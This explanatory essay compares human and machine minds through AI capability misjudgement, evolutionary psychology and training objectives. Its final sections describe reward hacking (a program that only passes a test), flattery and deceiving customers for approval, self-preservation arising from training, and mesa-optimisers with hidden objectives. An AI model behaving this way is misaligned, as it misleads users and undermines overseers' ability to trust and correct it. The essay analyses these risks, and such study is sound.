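Some invented numbers can illustrate her reasoning. She thinks the model is equally likely to be strong or weak. From her experience of people, she assumes that a strong worker solves such an integral 60% of the time and counts the boxes correctly 99% of the time. She assumes that a weak worker solves it 5% of the time but still counts correctly 90% of the time. Before the demonstration, she would expect correct counts in 94.5% of the photographs, the average of 90% and 99%. Seeing the model solve the integral raises her probability that it is strong from 50% to about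 92%, because a strong worker is twelve times as likely to solve it. She now expects correct counts in about 98% of the photographs (0.92 × 99% + 0.08 × 90%).

Suppose the model counts correctly in 70% of the photographs. She expected about two wrong counts in every hundred and gets thirty. Her arithmetic is correct, and her conclusion would have been reasonable for a newly hired mathematician. Her mistake was assuming that anything able to solve the integral must be at least 90% reliable at counting. That holds for people because they learn to count long before they learn calculus. A model can learn to solve integrals from text without becoming any good at finding the edges of boxes in a photograph, so its success with the integral was almost no evidence that it could count the boxes.

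The demonstration did harm mainly by making it seem unnecessary to check the model's counts. If she had counted the boxes in twenty photographs herself and compared her counts with the model's, she would probably have found about six wrong counts. That would have taught her more about its counting than watching it solve integrals.

### Would a cleverer AI be a kinder one?

People also infer an AI's moral character from its intelligence. In a pilot study for a larger project, reported in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), 331 people in the United Kingdom read either that experts expect AI to surpass human intelligence or that they expect it never to come close. The first group expected AI to be more moral, with an average rating of 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.57 in the second group. The first group also trusted AI more, but considered it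 more dangerous (5.08 compared with 4.05).

Even the optimistic readers expected AI to be less moral than the average human. People still expected a brilliant machine to be somewhat more moral than a stupid one, but that inference is unreliable if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right.

A more intelligent system might seem more moral only because it knows more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, which includes knowing moral norms and predicting the effects of an action, from moral motivation, which includes wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were. In one study, 362 people read about a sudden breakthrough that took either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI from very low to superhuman intelligence. Participants expected moral competence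 to rise most, but they also expected moral motivation to rise, and by more for the AI than for Tom.

The pattern held across nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. When Myers and Everett asked directly how the breakthrough would change Tom or OmegaAI, participants said it would increase moral motivation in both. In that study, participants also expected it to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. But greater intelligence did not consistently make AI seem more dangerous across the studies. In some it made AI seem less dangerous, and in others it made no clear difference.

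Part of the rise in motivation ratings may be reasonable. An AI with very low intelligence may seem too simple to want anything, including to help others. Once it is intelligent, it could have good motives, and people may raise their rating for that reason alone. Tom is a person and presumably cared about others before the breakthrough, so his rating had less room to rise. This would explain why the effect was larger for the AI without assuming that people think intelligence makes a machine kind. The studies also used short written scenarios about imaginary systems, and the participants, mainly British, could not watch Tom or OmegaAI act.

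Myers and Everett accept that, among the AI systems companies have released, the more capable ones tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. They attribute this to deliberate safety training. On their view, people who expect more capable systems to be more moral are roughly right about current products, but for the wrong reason, and would be badly wrong about a capable system that had never had such training. They also doubt that agreement with human judgements shows any real concern for human welfare. That doubt is fair, but it means their studies cannot show how much people overestimate AI systems' moral motivation, because nobody has an independent measure of it.

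People may also have less flattering expectations of AI. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports that people expect an AI's moral advice to lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, and that they distrust advisers who lean that way. This expectation is close to the mechanomorphic picture of a cold calculator. Someone could consistently expect a cleverer machine to understand and care about morality more, but still to reason about it by adding up the consequences.

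*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the best survey of people's beliefs about AI feelings. It covers 3,500 people from representative samples of US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning its development, so at least a few people must have supported both.

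These answers are three years old, and they depend as much on what was asked as on when. It is much easier to believe that some AI system is sentient than that language models in general feel emotions. That may be why Chen and colleagues' participants rated language models so low for emotion, though the average could be low even if a minority were convinced that the models feel emotions. That minority is over-attributing if no present system feels anything, but if one does, the people who deny it are under-attributing, and a survey cannot settle which group is right.

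### Does experience correct the errors?

In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues gave 203 online workers in the United States 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants guessed how many questions they had got right and how many another contestant had. For half of the participants, the other contestant was a person, and for the rest it was an AI system. Kelly and colleagues chose language models that were about as accurate as the people on each topic, so any difference in the guesses would reflect what participants expected of AI.

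One third of the participants never saw the real scores. In this group, those judging an AI guessed that it had answered 3.0 more questions correctly than they had, while those judging a person guessed only 0.8 more. The other participants saw both scores after every set, and their guesses improved quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. This feedback removed much of the over-attribution, but after 16 rounds, participants who had watched a high-scoring AI still rated it about 0.6 points above an equally good person.

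Participants were slower to learn where the AI was strong and where it was weak. Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to estimate what people believed about its ability in each topic, and found that people expected an AI's ability to vary less between topics than a person's. Participants kept expecting the AI's abilities to rise and fall together even after seeing evidence that they didn't, though each topic came up only four times, which gave them little to learn from. The finding also seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which a model's answer on one subject usually didn't change what people expected of it on another. One possible explanation is that people who already expect a machine to know nearly everything have little reason to raise their estimate after one more right answer.

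Dreyfuss and Raux gave people much more practice. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants chose whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, then saw whether their choice succeeded. Each problem was either blue or green. Humans succeeded on 78% of blue problems and 23% of green ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for blue problems and the AI for green ones. For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and for the rest it was a plain "black box".

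After all 60 rounds, 34% of the people with the chatbot chose the AI for both colours, compared with 15% of the people with the black box. Most people in both groups chose the best policy, but fewer did so with the chatbot (55%) than with the black box (73%). Some mistakes are understandable, because participants saw only the results of their own choices, and it takes many trials to tell a success rate of 78% from one of 66%. But both groups faced the same difficulty, so it cannot explain the gap between them. The human-like presentation apparently made the best policy harder to learn, though the groups were small and the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

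In these experiments, people learned immediately whether each answer was right or wrong, which rarely happens in everyday use. The stockroom manager, for example, will not discover the miscounts until someone checks the shelves. People may never find out whether they are right about an AI's feelings and motives, and there is little sign that familiarity changes what they believe about them. In two of the pilot studies by Myers and Everett, people who said they knew more about AI did not expect it to be significantly more or less moral, although self-reported knowledge is a poor measure of experience. Anthis and colleagues found that Americans attributed more mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but a Google engineer's claim that the company's chatbot was sentient was also widely reported in that period, so the results cannot separate the effect of using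 AI from the effect of reading about it.

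## What did evolution build into human minds?

Organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", where fitness means success in passing on genes, according to *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992). People descend from those who left the most descendants, but that does not mean they want, deep down, to have as many as possible themselves. Couples use contraception, and few men volunteer as sperm donors, although that would be an easy way to father many children. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides helped to found evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by the problems that human ancestors had to solve.

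Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) opens by quoting Tooby and Cosmides, then discusses the taste for sugar. Calories used to be scarce, so people who liked sugar ate more of the foods that kept them alive and left more children, until nearly everyone had inherited the liking. A taste bud detects certain molecules and, through the brain's reward circuits, makes the eater want more of the same food. Nothing in it represents children or health. Ice cream combines more sugar, fat and salt than any food our ancestors ate, so people crave it even when it damages their health.

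People's tastes reflect what helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it helps anyone now. If tastes instead tracked what helps people reproduce today, those who ate too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, according to *adaptation executors*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong.

Carrying out adaptations doesn't rule out planning. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that evolution supplied hunger, and the hungry person worked out for themselves how to open a fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. People can be very inventive in pursuing what their drives make them want, but they rarely ask whether it will leave them with more descendants.

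People like to explain things by purposes, and even physicists will say informally that a particle "wants to decay". Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that this habit, together with natural selection's resemblance to the pursuit of a goal, leads biologists from talking about evolution's "goal" to assuming that organisms share it. Robin Dunbar, for example, traced the variety of social systems within a species to a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides accept such rules as thought experiments, and the rules may predict behaviour well when present conditions resemble past ones. But people who followed Dunbar's rule would use contraception only to space their children, and many people use it to have none.

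### How anger can pay

Tooby and Cosmides explain emotions as adaptations that adjust how an organism operates to suit situations its ancestors met repeatedly. Theft by a neighbour is plausibly one such situation. Suppose a man in a band of thirty people discovers that a neighbour has taken meat from him worth 4 units of food. If they fought, he would lose another 6 units through injuries and wasted time, and the thief would lose 10. If the two men never met again and nobody else heard about the theft, fighting would only raise the victim's loss from 4 units to 10, so he would do better to let it go.

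But they will live side by side for years. Say that his neighbours will have twenty more chances to steal from him over the next year. If they expect him to put up with it, they take ten of those chances, and he loses another 40 units. If he fights now and they expect him to fight again, only one of them tries it, which costs him 4 units for the meat and 6 for the fight. Over the year, putting up with theft costs him 44 units and fighting costs him 20. More generally, revenge pays when

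thefts prevented × loss per theft > number of fights × cost per fight

In this case, nine prevented thefts save him 36 units, and two fights cost him 12.

This result holds only if the same people keep dealing with each other, or if news of the fight reaches others who might steal. The victim must be able to find out who robbed him. Thieves must also expect to lose more than they gain. A thief gains 4 units by stealing and loses 10 in a fight, so the victim has to fight back more than 40% of the time. Fighting must not hurt the victim too much, either. If the thief has four brothers and the victim loses more than 18 units in each fight, the victim is better off giving up the meat.

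A calm person with enough foresight could do this sum and decide to fight. However, she would also let a theft pass whenever she expected to lose more by fighting than she would save, and a clever thief would wait for such an occasion. An angry person may hit back even then, which makes her a worse target. Anger can spread without anyone in the band understanding this, as long as a quick temper is partly inherited and those who hit back keep more of their food. The trait can spread even while it is rare, because the angry person herself benefits.

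These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure how much fights harmed people a hundred thousand years ago. The example shows only that anger could have been beneficial, not that it evolved for this reason. But it does help explain some anger that is otherwise puzzling. Tooby and Cosmides write that the evolved mind "meets the present only as a version of the past". A driver may furiously chase a stranger who cut in front of him on the motorway, even though the conditions that made revenge worthwhile are missing, since they will never meet again and nobody he knows is watching.

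An AI system has no ancestors whose neighbours took their meat, so harming it is not by itself a reason to expect it to get angry.

### Fear, status and fairness

Fear can be useful even when it is nearly always mistaken. Suppose running from a rustle in the grass uses 1 unit of energy, and failing to run from a leopard does as much harm as losing 1,000 units. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a leopard is above one in a thousand. An animal that ran only when a leopard was probable would save energy but be likely to die sooner. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives examples of fears that animals have without learning them. Mice defend themselves against looming shapes, which may be birds of prey, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine.

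Natural selection favors status-seeking when higher rank brings more food, allies or mates, and when people can raise their rank through effort without losing more than they gain. Once people care about rank for its own sake, they go on caring about it even when it doesn't affect how many children they have. For example, a novelist may long for the admiration of readers she will never meet.

A sense of fairness can benefit people who share food repeatedly and can choose their partners. A hunter who accepts a tenth of the catch today will probably get a tenth tomorrow. If she angrily refuses it, she loses a small meal, but her partner may offer more next time, or she may find a better partner. If she can't find another partner or punish this one, refusing leaves her hungry. These benefits don't establish whether a sense of fairness is innate, because a habit that children learn from their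 parents would bring the same benefits.

### Why humans share one design

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that sexual reproduction forces complex adaptations to be nearly universal, because a complex adaptation, such as an eye, depends on many genes working together, and each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes. This gives a reason to expect people to have the same emotions despite their many genetic differences.

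Suppose that a mental ability needs particular versions of ten genes, and that half the population has each version. If the versions occur independently, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. That person passes on a random half of her genes, so most of her children will lack part of the set and won't have the ability. If 99% of people have each version, about 90% have all ten. A gene that is useful only in combination with nine others therefore can't spread reliably until the other nine are common, so selection builds complicated machinery piece by piece.

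One set of genes can still produce more than one design. Tooby and Cosmides note that diet makes a female ant into a worker or a queen, though it can't make her into another species. Human males and females also share almost all their genes, and a few genes set development on one course or the other. The remaining inherited differences between people should mostly be differences of degree, such as how easily someone gets angry. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that many of them are accidents of mutation or side effects of protection against parasites. Parasites that have adapted to one person's body chemistry do less well in another's, so unusual chemistry is an advantage, and it may also affect temperament. Differences of degree can still be large enough that someone who is hardly ever afraid lives very differently from someone who is afraid most of the time.

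Yudkowsky calls his popular version of this argument "the psychic unity of humankind". He adds that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise and show them with the same facial expressions. The genetic argument implies that humans share complex machinery, but only evidence can show which emotions and expressions are part of it, and psychologists still dispute how uniform the expressions are.

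The argument applies only to a population that interbreeds, so it gives no reason to expect the same machinery in an AI, however intelligent.

### How limits shaped human thought

People also share limits that machines may not have. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that many familiar features of human thought arise because each person has little time, a single brain and no way to copy its contents into another.

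People had to learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from few examples, because they would have been killed before seeing thousands. Even a long life lasts less than a million hours. People therefore rely on strong inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. A machine can often learn with weaker biases because its makers can give it more data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk without a break for over 5,000 years to produce that many words. He also thinks the length of a human life helps to explain childhood. Exploring is most valuable to people with many years left to use what they find, so it makes sense to explore while young and rely on the results later.

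The Rubik's cube shows the effect of limited computation. Twenty moves are enough to solve any scrambled cube, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that they fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side, and their whole method fits in a short booklet. Griffiths describes this kind of trade-off with a measure from AI research called rational metareasoning:

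value of a way of thinking = expected benefit of the action it leads to − cost of the thinking

By this measure, a quick rule that sometimes fails can be better than a perfect calculation. Griffiths uses this measure to explain why psychologists see people as error-prone while computer scientists see them as impressively efficient.

People can't copy what is in their brains, so they need language, teaching and writing to pass on what they have learned. An intelligent machine could send its data to another copy of itself just before it was destroyed, and the loss might not matter much. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people more where they face the same limits, as a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth would. Machines on Earth have limits too, since somebody has to pay for the computing. An AI that breaks a task into subgoals may therefore be saving computation for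 the same reason people do, without resembling them in much else.

By the usual textbook figures, the fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second and the slowest at about one, whereas signals in a computer's wiring travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. A large AI data centre draws millions of times as much power as the brain, though it may also serve millions of people. Conscious thought is even more limited. Korteling and colleagues repeat an estimate that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has a capacity of 10 to 50 bits per second, although that unit measures speed rather than capacity. Psychologists more often count how many separate items a person can hold at once, and common estimates are between three and five. Dresp-Langley (2021),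 in *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines*, adds that people's response times rise roughly in proportion to the amount of information they must process.

The genome is another bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of the 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 quadrillion bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, compared with the factor of a million that Zador gives.

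The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a complete plan. (A complete plan can be enough for a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections.) Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate, and that inherited wiring lets animals learn the rest quickly. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a follow-up from 2024, supports the idea that a short description can contain a skill. It compresses the connections of an artificial network into a much smaller "genome". A new network built from this genome can perform well without further training.

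### Why easy things can be hard to build

Moravec explained his paradox by how long ago our skills evolved. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had a long time to improve these abilities. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. In a passage that Zador quotes, Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said that it is not especially difficult in itself but only seems so when people do it.

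How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Most people find it hard to multiply 17 by 24 because they have to keep the intermediate results in working memory, but a calculator needs only a handful of operations. Tying a shoelace feels effortless, but Korteling and colleagues point out that it involves many millions of signals from the eyes, muscles and organs of balance, which the brain processes in parallel and without conscious attention. Because people notice effort where their abilities are weak, they overlook the enormous amount of processing behind what they do well.

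Korteling and colleagues also suggest that some errors in reasoning arise because evolution built new abilities out of old parts. In lateral inhibition, for example, active nerve cells suppress their neighbours, which exaggerates contrasts. This helps animals see edges, but it could distort a judgement that requires weighing evidence precisely. The link from nerve cells to particular errors of judgement is speculative, since many other processes occur in between.

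Moravec's explanation applies best when engineers try to work out how a skill operates and then program it. An old, unconscious skill is hard to copy that way because nobody can describe how they do it. Training avoids part of the problem because developers can use examples or a way of scoring results instead of a description of the skill. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox ever predicted which problems would be hard for AI. He thinks it reflects which problems researchers consider worth working on. If they ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and give up on tasks that are hard for both, the remaining tasks will make it seem that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

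The AI of 2026 fits the paradox only in part. Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that nobody could build a machine to load a dishwasher. Language models have since made his claim about language out of date. Holding a conversation and naming the objects in a photograph are easy for people, and machines now do both well, along with hard things like writing software. The paradox holds up best for physical work. Anyone with an internet connection can get a chatbot to write a computer program, but probably no robot on general sale can yet reliably clear the table in an unfamiliar house. Even if such a robot appears soon, how hard a task feels to people will still be a poor measure of how much computation it takes.

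### Disputes over evolutionary psychology

The philosopher David Buller summarises evolutionary psychology as the view that the mind consists of "hundreds or thousands" of genetically specified modules, each evolved to solve a particular problem. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) come close to this view in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, where they propose that people have innate concepts of mothers, snakes, numbers, cheaters and "perhaps thousands of others". They argue mainly against the idea that the mind is a blank slate with a few general-purpose methods of learning, which they say most social scientists assume.

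Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, deny that natural selection has programmed most human behaviour into the genome. They call evolutionary psychology a series of "just-so" stories, and object that people in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, did not all live in the same environment. The first criticism is fair when an account shows only how a trait could have been advantageous, as the example of the stolen meat does. The second damages some accounts more than others, because ancestral diets and climates varied a great deal, but it is hard to think of a human environment without thieves, rivals or dangerous animals.

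The contrast with machines holds even without thousands of modules, as long as human emotions and drives owe something to problems our ancestors faced and a system doesn't acquire them just by being intelligent. Separate histories can still produce similar minds. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, point out that the brains of birds and mammals have evolved separately for 340 million years and have quite different structures, but that both groups learn by association, avoid predators and make decisions in similar ways. Machines that have to see or plan might likewise arrive at some of the methods people use. But birds and mammals all had to eat, escape predators and mate, so their similarity is little reason to expect human drives in a machine that does none of these.

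One part of the dispute matters for machines that learn from human writing, because if people get most of their motives from culture, much of what forms those motives is available in text, and a language model might pick it up. Tooby and Cosmides think that culture works through evolved mechanisms. On their account, a child can learn from other people how much to fear snakes because she already has a system for fearing them. A language model could learn what frightened people say about snakes and still lack that system, in which case it would not feel the fear itself.

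## What does training build into a machine mind?

Training keeps the changes to a network that improve its score on an objective. So to find a machine's counterpart to hunger or fear, we need to know what the objective favours and what it leaves out. For a language model, the objectives of pretraining and reinforcement learning can each be written in one line.

### What the objectives measure

In pretraining, the model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. Training lowers this number:

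L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L is the loss, or average prediction error, and N is the number of tokens in the text. xₜ is the actual token at position t, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for positions 1 to N. Each logarithm is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability approaches 0. The minus sign turns it into a penalty, which is largest when the model was confidently wrong.

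Suppose a model, given the words "Bats are", assigns 70% to "blind", 20% to "mammals" and 10% to "nocturnal". If the next word in the text is "mammals", the penalty is −log 0.2, or about 1.61 (using natural logarithms). Training then adjusts the weights to make "mammals" a little more likely. If its probability rose to 25%, the penalty would fall to about 1.39.

Suppose that out of every hundred writers, 70 continue with "blind", 20 with "mammals" and 10 with "nocturnal". The model's original probabilities would give an average penalty of about 0.80. A model that gave 98% to "blind" and 1% to each of the others would average about 1.40. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match what people write. Bats can see, but a model that gave "blind" almost no chance would incur a heavy penalty every time somebody repeated the mistake. Some writers are zoologists, so learning that bats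 can see also lowers the average penalty, as does working out from the earlier text whether the writer is a zoologist.

The formula has no term for whether a statement is true, whether it helps the reader or whether the model survives. The training text also already exists, so the model's outputs can't change what text comes next, and pretraining doesn't reward it for influencing anyone.

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward:

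J = Σ p(y) × R(y)

Here y is one possible answer or series of actions, p(y) is the probability that the system produces it, and R(y) is the score it receives, with the sum taken over every possible y. Suppose developers ask a model for a program and award 1 point if the program passes a test. The model writes a working program 30% of the time, writes one that just contains the answers the test expects 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. J is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. J would rise to 0.6 if training turned a third of the failures into working programs, or if it turned them into cheating programs instead.

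In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect what happens next, so training can favour planning, persistence and gathering information. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which helps keep the trained model's answers similar to human writing.

### Karpathy's comparison with animals

Andrej Karpathy's *The space of minds*, a short essay from November 2025, compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks the difference in objectives matters more than the differences in hardware or learning method. Evolution selected animals for survival, while training rewards language models for solving problems or getting upvotes.

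Karpathy contrasts an animal, which has a body to keep alive and a continuous stream of consciousness, with a language model, which starts from fixed weights, processes its tokens and then "dies". He is right about the body, but death is a misleading comparison because the weights remain after a conversation ends, and the next one starts from the same weights.

Natural selection gave animals drives for power, status and reproduction, along with quick responses such as fear and disgust. A language model gets most of its training signal from human text, and Karpathy calls it a "shape shifter" that can imitate any part of that text. This fits the pretraining objective, which rewards predicting the next word equally whether the speaker is a bully or a nurse.

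Animals that live in groups must keep track of friends, rivals and alliances. Karpathy contrasts this with how companies test versions of a model on users and favour those that bring more people back each day. He says a language model therefore "deeply craves an upvote from the average user", which leads to flattery. Flattery is likely, but a habit of agreeing would produce it without any craving. The contrast with social animals is also too sharp. Predicting the next line of a quarrel often requires tracking what each person knows and wants, so pretraining favours some ability to model other minds, even though the model has no allies or enemies of its own.

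Karpathy says that animals have curiosity and play, whereas reinforcement learning gives models an "innate urge to guess" what the task is so that they can collect the reward. Training will make this guessing more common if it raises the score, whether or not the model has anything like an urge.

His last contrast is that an animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, so selection favours general ability, while a language model can fail at a task and carry on. He expects models to be uneven, with strengths and weaknesses that do not follow the human order of difficulty, and gives the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry". The errors that Dreyfuss and Raux found in ChatGPT's maths in 2023 fit this. The strawberry example is weaker, because a language model receives tokens rather than letters, which makes spelling questions hard for a separate reason. Newer models also usually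 get this one right. The threat of death does not make animals good at everything either, since moths still fly round lamps until they are exhausted.

Karpathy reports no experiments, so his list is best read as a set of predictions about what training will favour.

### Which human drives could training produce?

Neither objective favours hunger, pain, sexual desire or love for one's children for its own sake, and a language model has no body to feed and no children to raise. It may still write convincingly about all of these, because people write about them. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human love and friendship depended on conditions that AI training lacks. Our ancestors had to cooperate and compete with other hunter-gatherers and find mates among them, while developers train AIs on human text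 and artificial problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that some people respond by proposing to train AIs in artificial tribes. Such training might well produce cooperation, but it could also recreate the conditions that made anger useful in the stolen meat example. Agents that retaliate might then get more reward and so do it more often, though this alone would not show that they felt angry.

Competition between AI systems might also make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich think it plausible that intelligent aliens would share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power, because natural selection probably shaped those aliens too. Whether this applies to AI depends on how systems spread. If programs copied themselves and competed for computers, selection would favour those best at getting copied, whatever their users wanted. Today, companies mostly decide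 which models to copy, and they have reason to choose the ones customers like. This favours models that please customers, and a model can do that by deceiving them if they don't find out.

Approval-seeking is therefore one human tendency that training could plausibly produce. Persistence is another, since a system that gives up early will often score nothing. Something like self-preservation could also arise, because a system cannot finish a task after someone switches it off. This would differ from an animal's fear of death, because a system that cared only about the task would shut down if that were the best way to complete it.

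### What copying does to a mind

A trained network is a list of numbers, so anyone with a copy can run the same network on another suitable computer, and its knowledge can outlast any machine that runs it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, contrasts this with what he calls mortal computation. What a person has learned lies in connections suited to the particular cells of one brain, so it dies with that brain. Hinton thinks the portability of digital networks takes extra energy, because digital chips need more power to give exactly the same result every time, while a brain can work with cells that all behave a little differently.

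Copying a network is also far faster than teaching a person. A network with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. A fast connection carrying 100 billion bits a second can send it in about 11 seconds. By a common estimate, speech carries about 40 bits a second, so reading the same file aloud would take nearly 900 years. Not all those bits represent knowledge, and the weights are useful only to a network with the same structure. But the receiving network gets the whole skill at once, including its faults, so copies tend to make the same mistakes, unlike pupils who learn from the same teacher.

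Copies can also learn together. In training, each copy can process different documents and compute changes to its weights. If the developers average these changes and apply them to every copy, each one learns from all the documents, most of which it never processed. In ordinary use, though, two copies that talk to different people share nothing unless somebody connects them, so they have the same abilities but different information.

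A language model's memory also differs from a person's. In the interview *AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel compares how much a model stores per token from its training and from a prompt. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of storage per token. When it reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than useful information, though they help explain why, as Karpathy tells Patel, a model gives vague answers about a book from its training and much better ones when a user supplies the chapter. He compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory, but a model's working memory can hold the entire chapter and a person's cannot.

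Most language models' weights don't change during use. A commenter on alignment researcher Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. A language model may also work out something new, but it keeps the result after the conversation only if someone saves the text or trains the model on it. Reinforcement learning on problems with automatic checks narrows this difference, because the model can improve without new human writing.

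Some researchers want machines to learn continuously, as animals do. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed aim to build a mind with a trillion adjustable numbers that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a brain uses. They have not built it yet. If they succeed, copies that learn from different experiences will diverge, and combining what they have learned will be harder than copying a file.

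Speed and direct connections can also make it unclear whether machines are separate systems or parts of one. Two human drivers approaching a junction each have to guess from speed and signals what the other will do. Korteling and colleagues point out that networked vehicles can avoid misunderstandings because they may be parts of one system running one algorithm. Suppose one car will reach the junction in 4 seconds and the other in 4.5, and each takes 1.5 seconds to cross. A program that controls both can delay the later car by one second, so that it arrives just as the other has cleared the junction, without any negotiation between them.

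This description depends on where the decision takes place. Two cars from rival makers might exchange messages while each minimizes its own travel time. Those cars would be separate systems, and one could gain by sending a false arrival time. Even cars with a single controller can collide if a sensor fails or a message arrives late.

### Why a trained system may not pursue its objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a network is trained on from any objective the network has. The network may have none, if it is only a collection of learned responses. But it may search among possible actions for those that score well on some internal measure. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal measure a mesa-objective. Training responds only to the network's outputs and doesn't compare the mesa-objective with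 the developers' objective, so a mismatch can persist as long as the same actions score well on both.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) illustrates how the same training can produce agents with different goals. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red things and getting reward. An agent that learned to pursue any one of these would score the same as long as the goal remained the only red object.

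Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that people misunderstand reward because the word suggests something pleasant that the agent wants. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, reward has a different function:

change in weights = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action. The network need not receive the reward as an input or have any concept of it. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has not strengthened any calculations about getting it pressed, so the robot has no particular reason to press it. Pressing it might even train the robot to press the button instead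 of tidying up.

Turner disputes the argument that, because training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it should produce agents that want reward. He replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who mainly want that. He also asks why a robot that worked in a blue room should come to value reward rather than blue walls, since both were present whenever it succeeded.

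Turner makes a strong case against the claim that reinforcement learning must produce reward-seekers, but he does not show that it won't. He concedes that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, which suggests that learners like us do care about reward to some extent. He also limits his argument to methods that don't plan with an explicit model of the world. According to a comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the search used by game-playing systems such as AlphaGo maximises reward directly, since it looks ahead for moves likely to win.

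Developers now build most assistants by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. The model's pretraining text describes rewards, examiners and people who cheat in tests. Unlike the tidying robot, the model may already contain calculations about what a scorer wants before it receives its first reward. If these calculations help it to score well, training will strengthen them. Turner's account of reward therefore gives some reason to expect reward-seeking in language models.

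It also suggests a way to test Karpathy's claim about upvotes. Researchers could credibly tell a flattering model that the user rewards only blunt criticism. A model that pursued approval would probably become blunt, while one that merely had a habit of agreeing might keep flattering.

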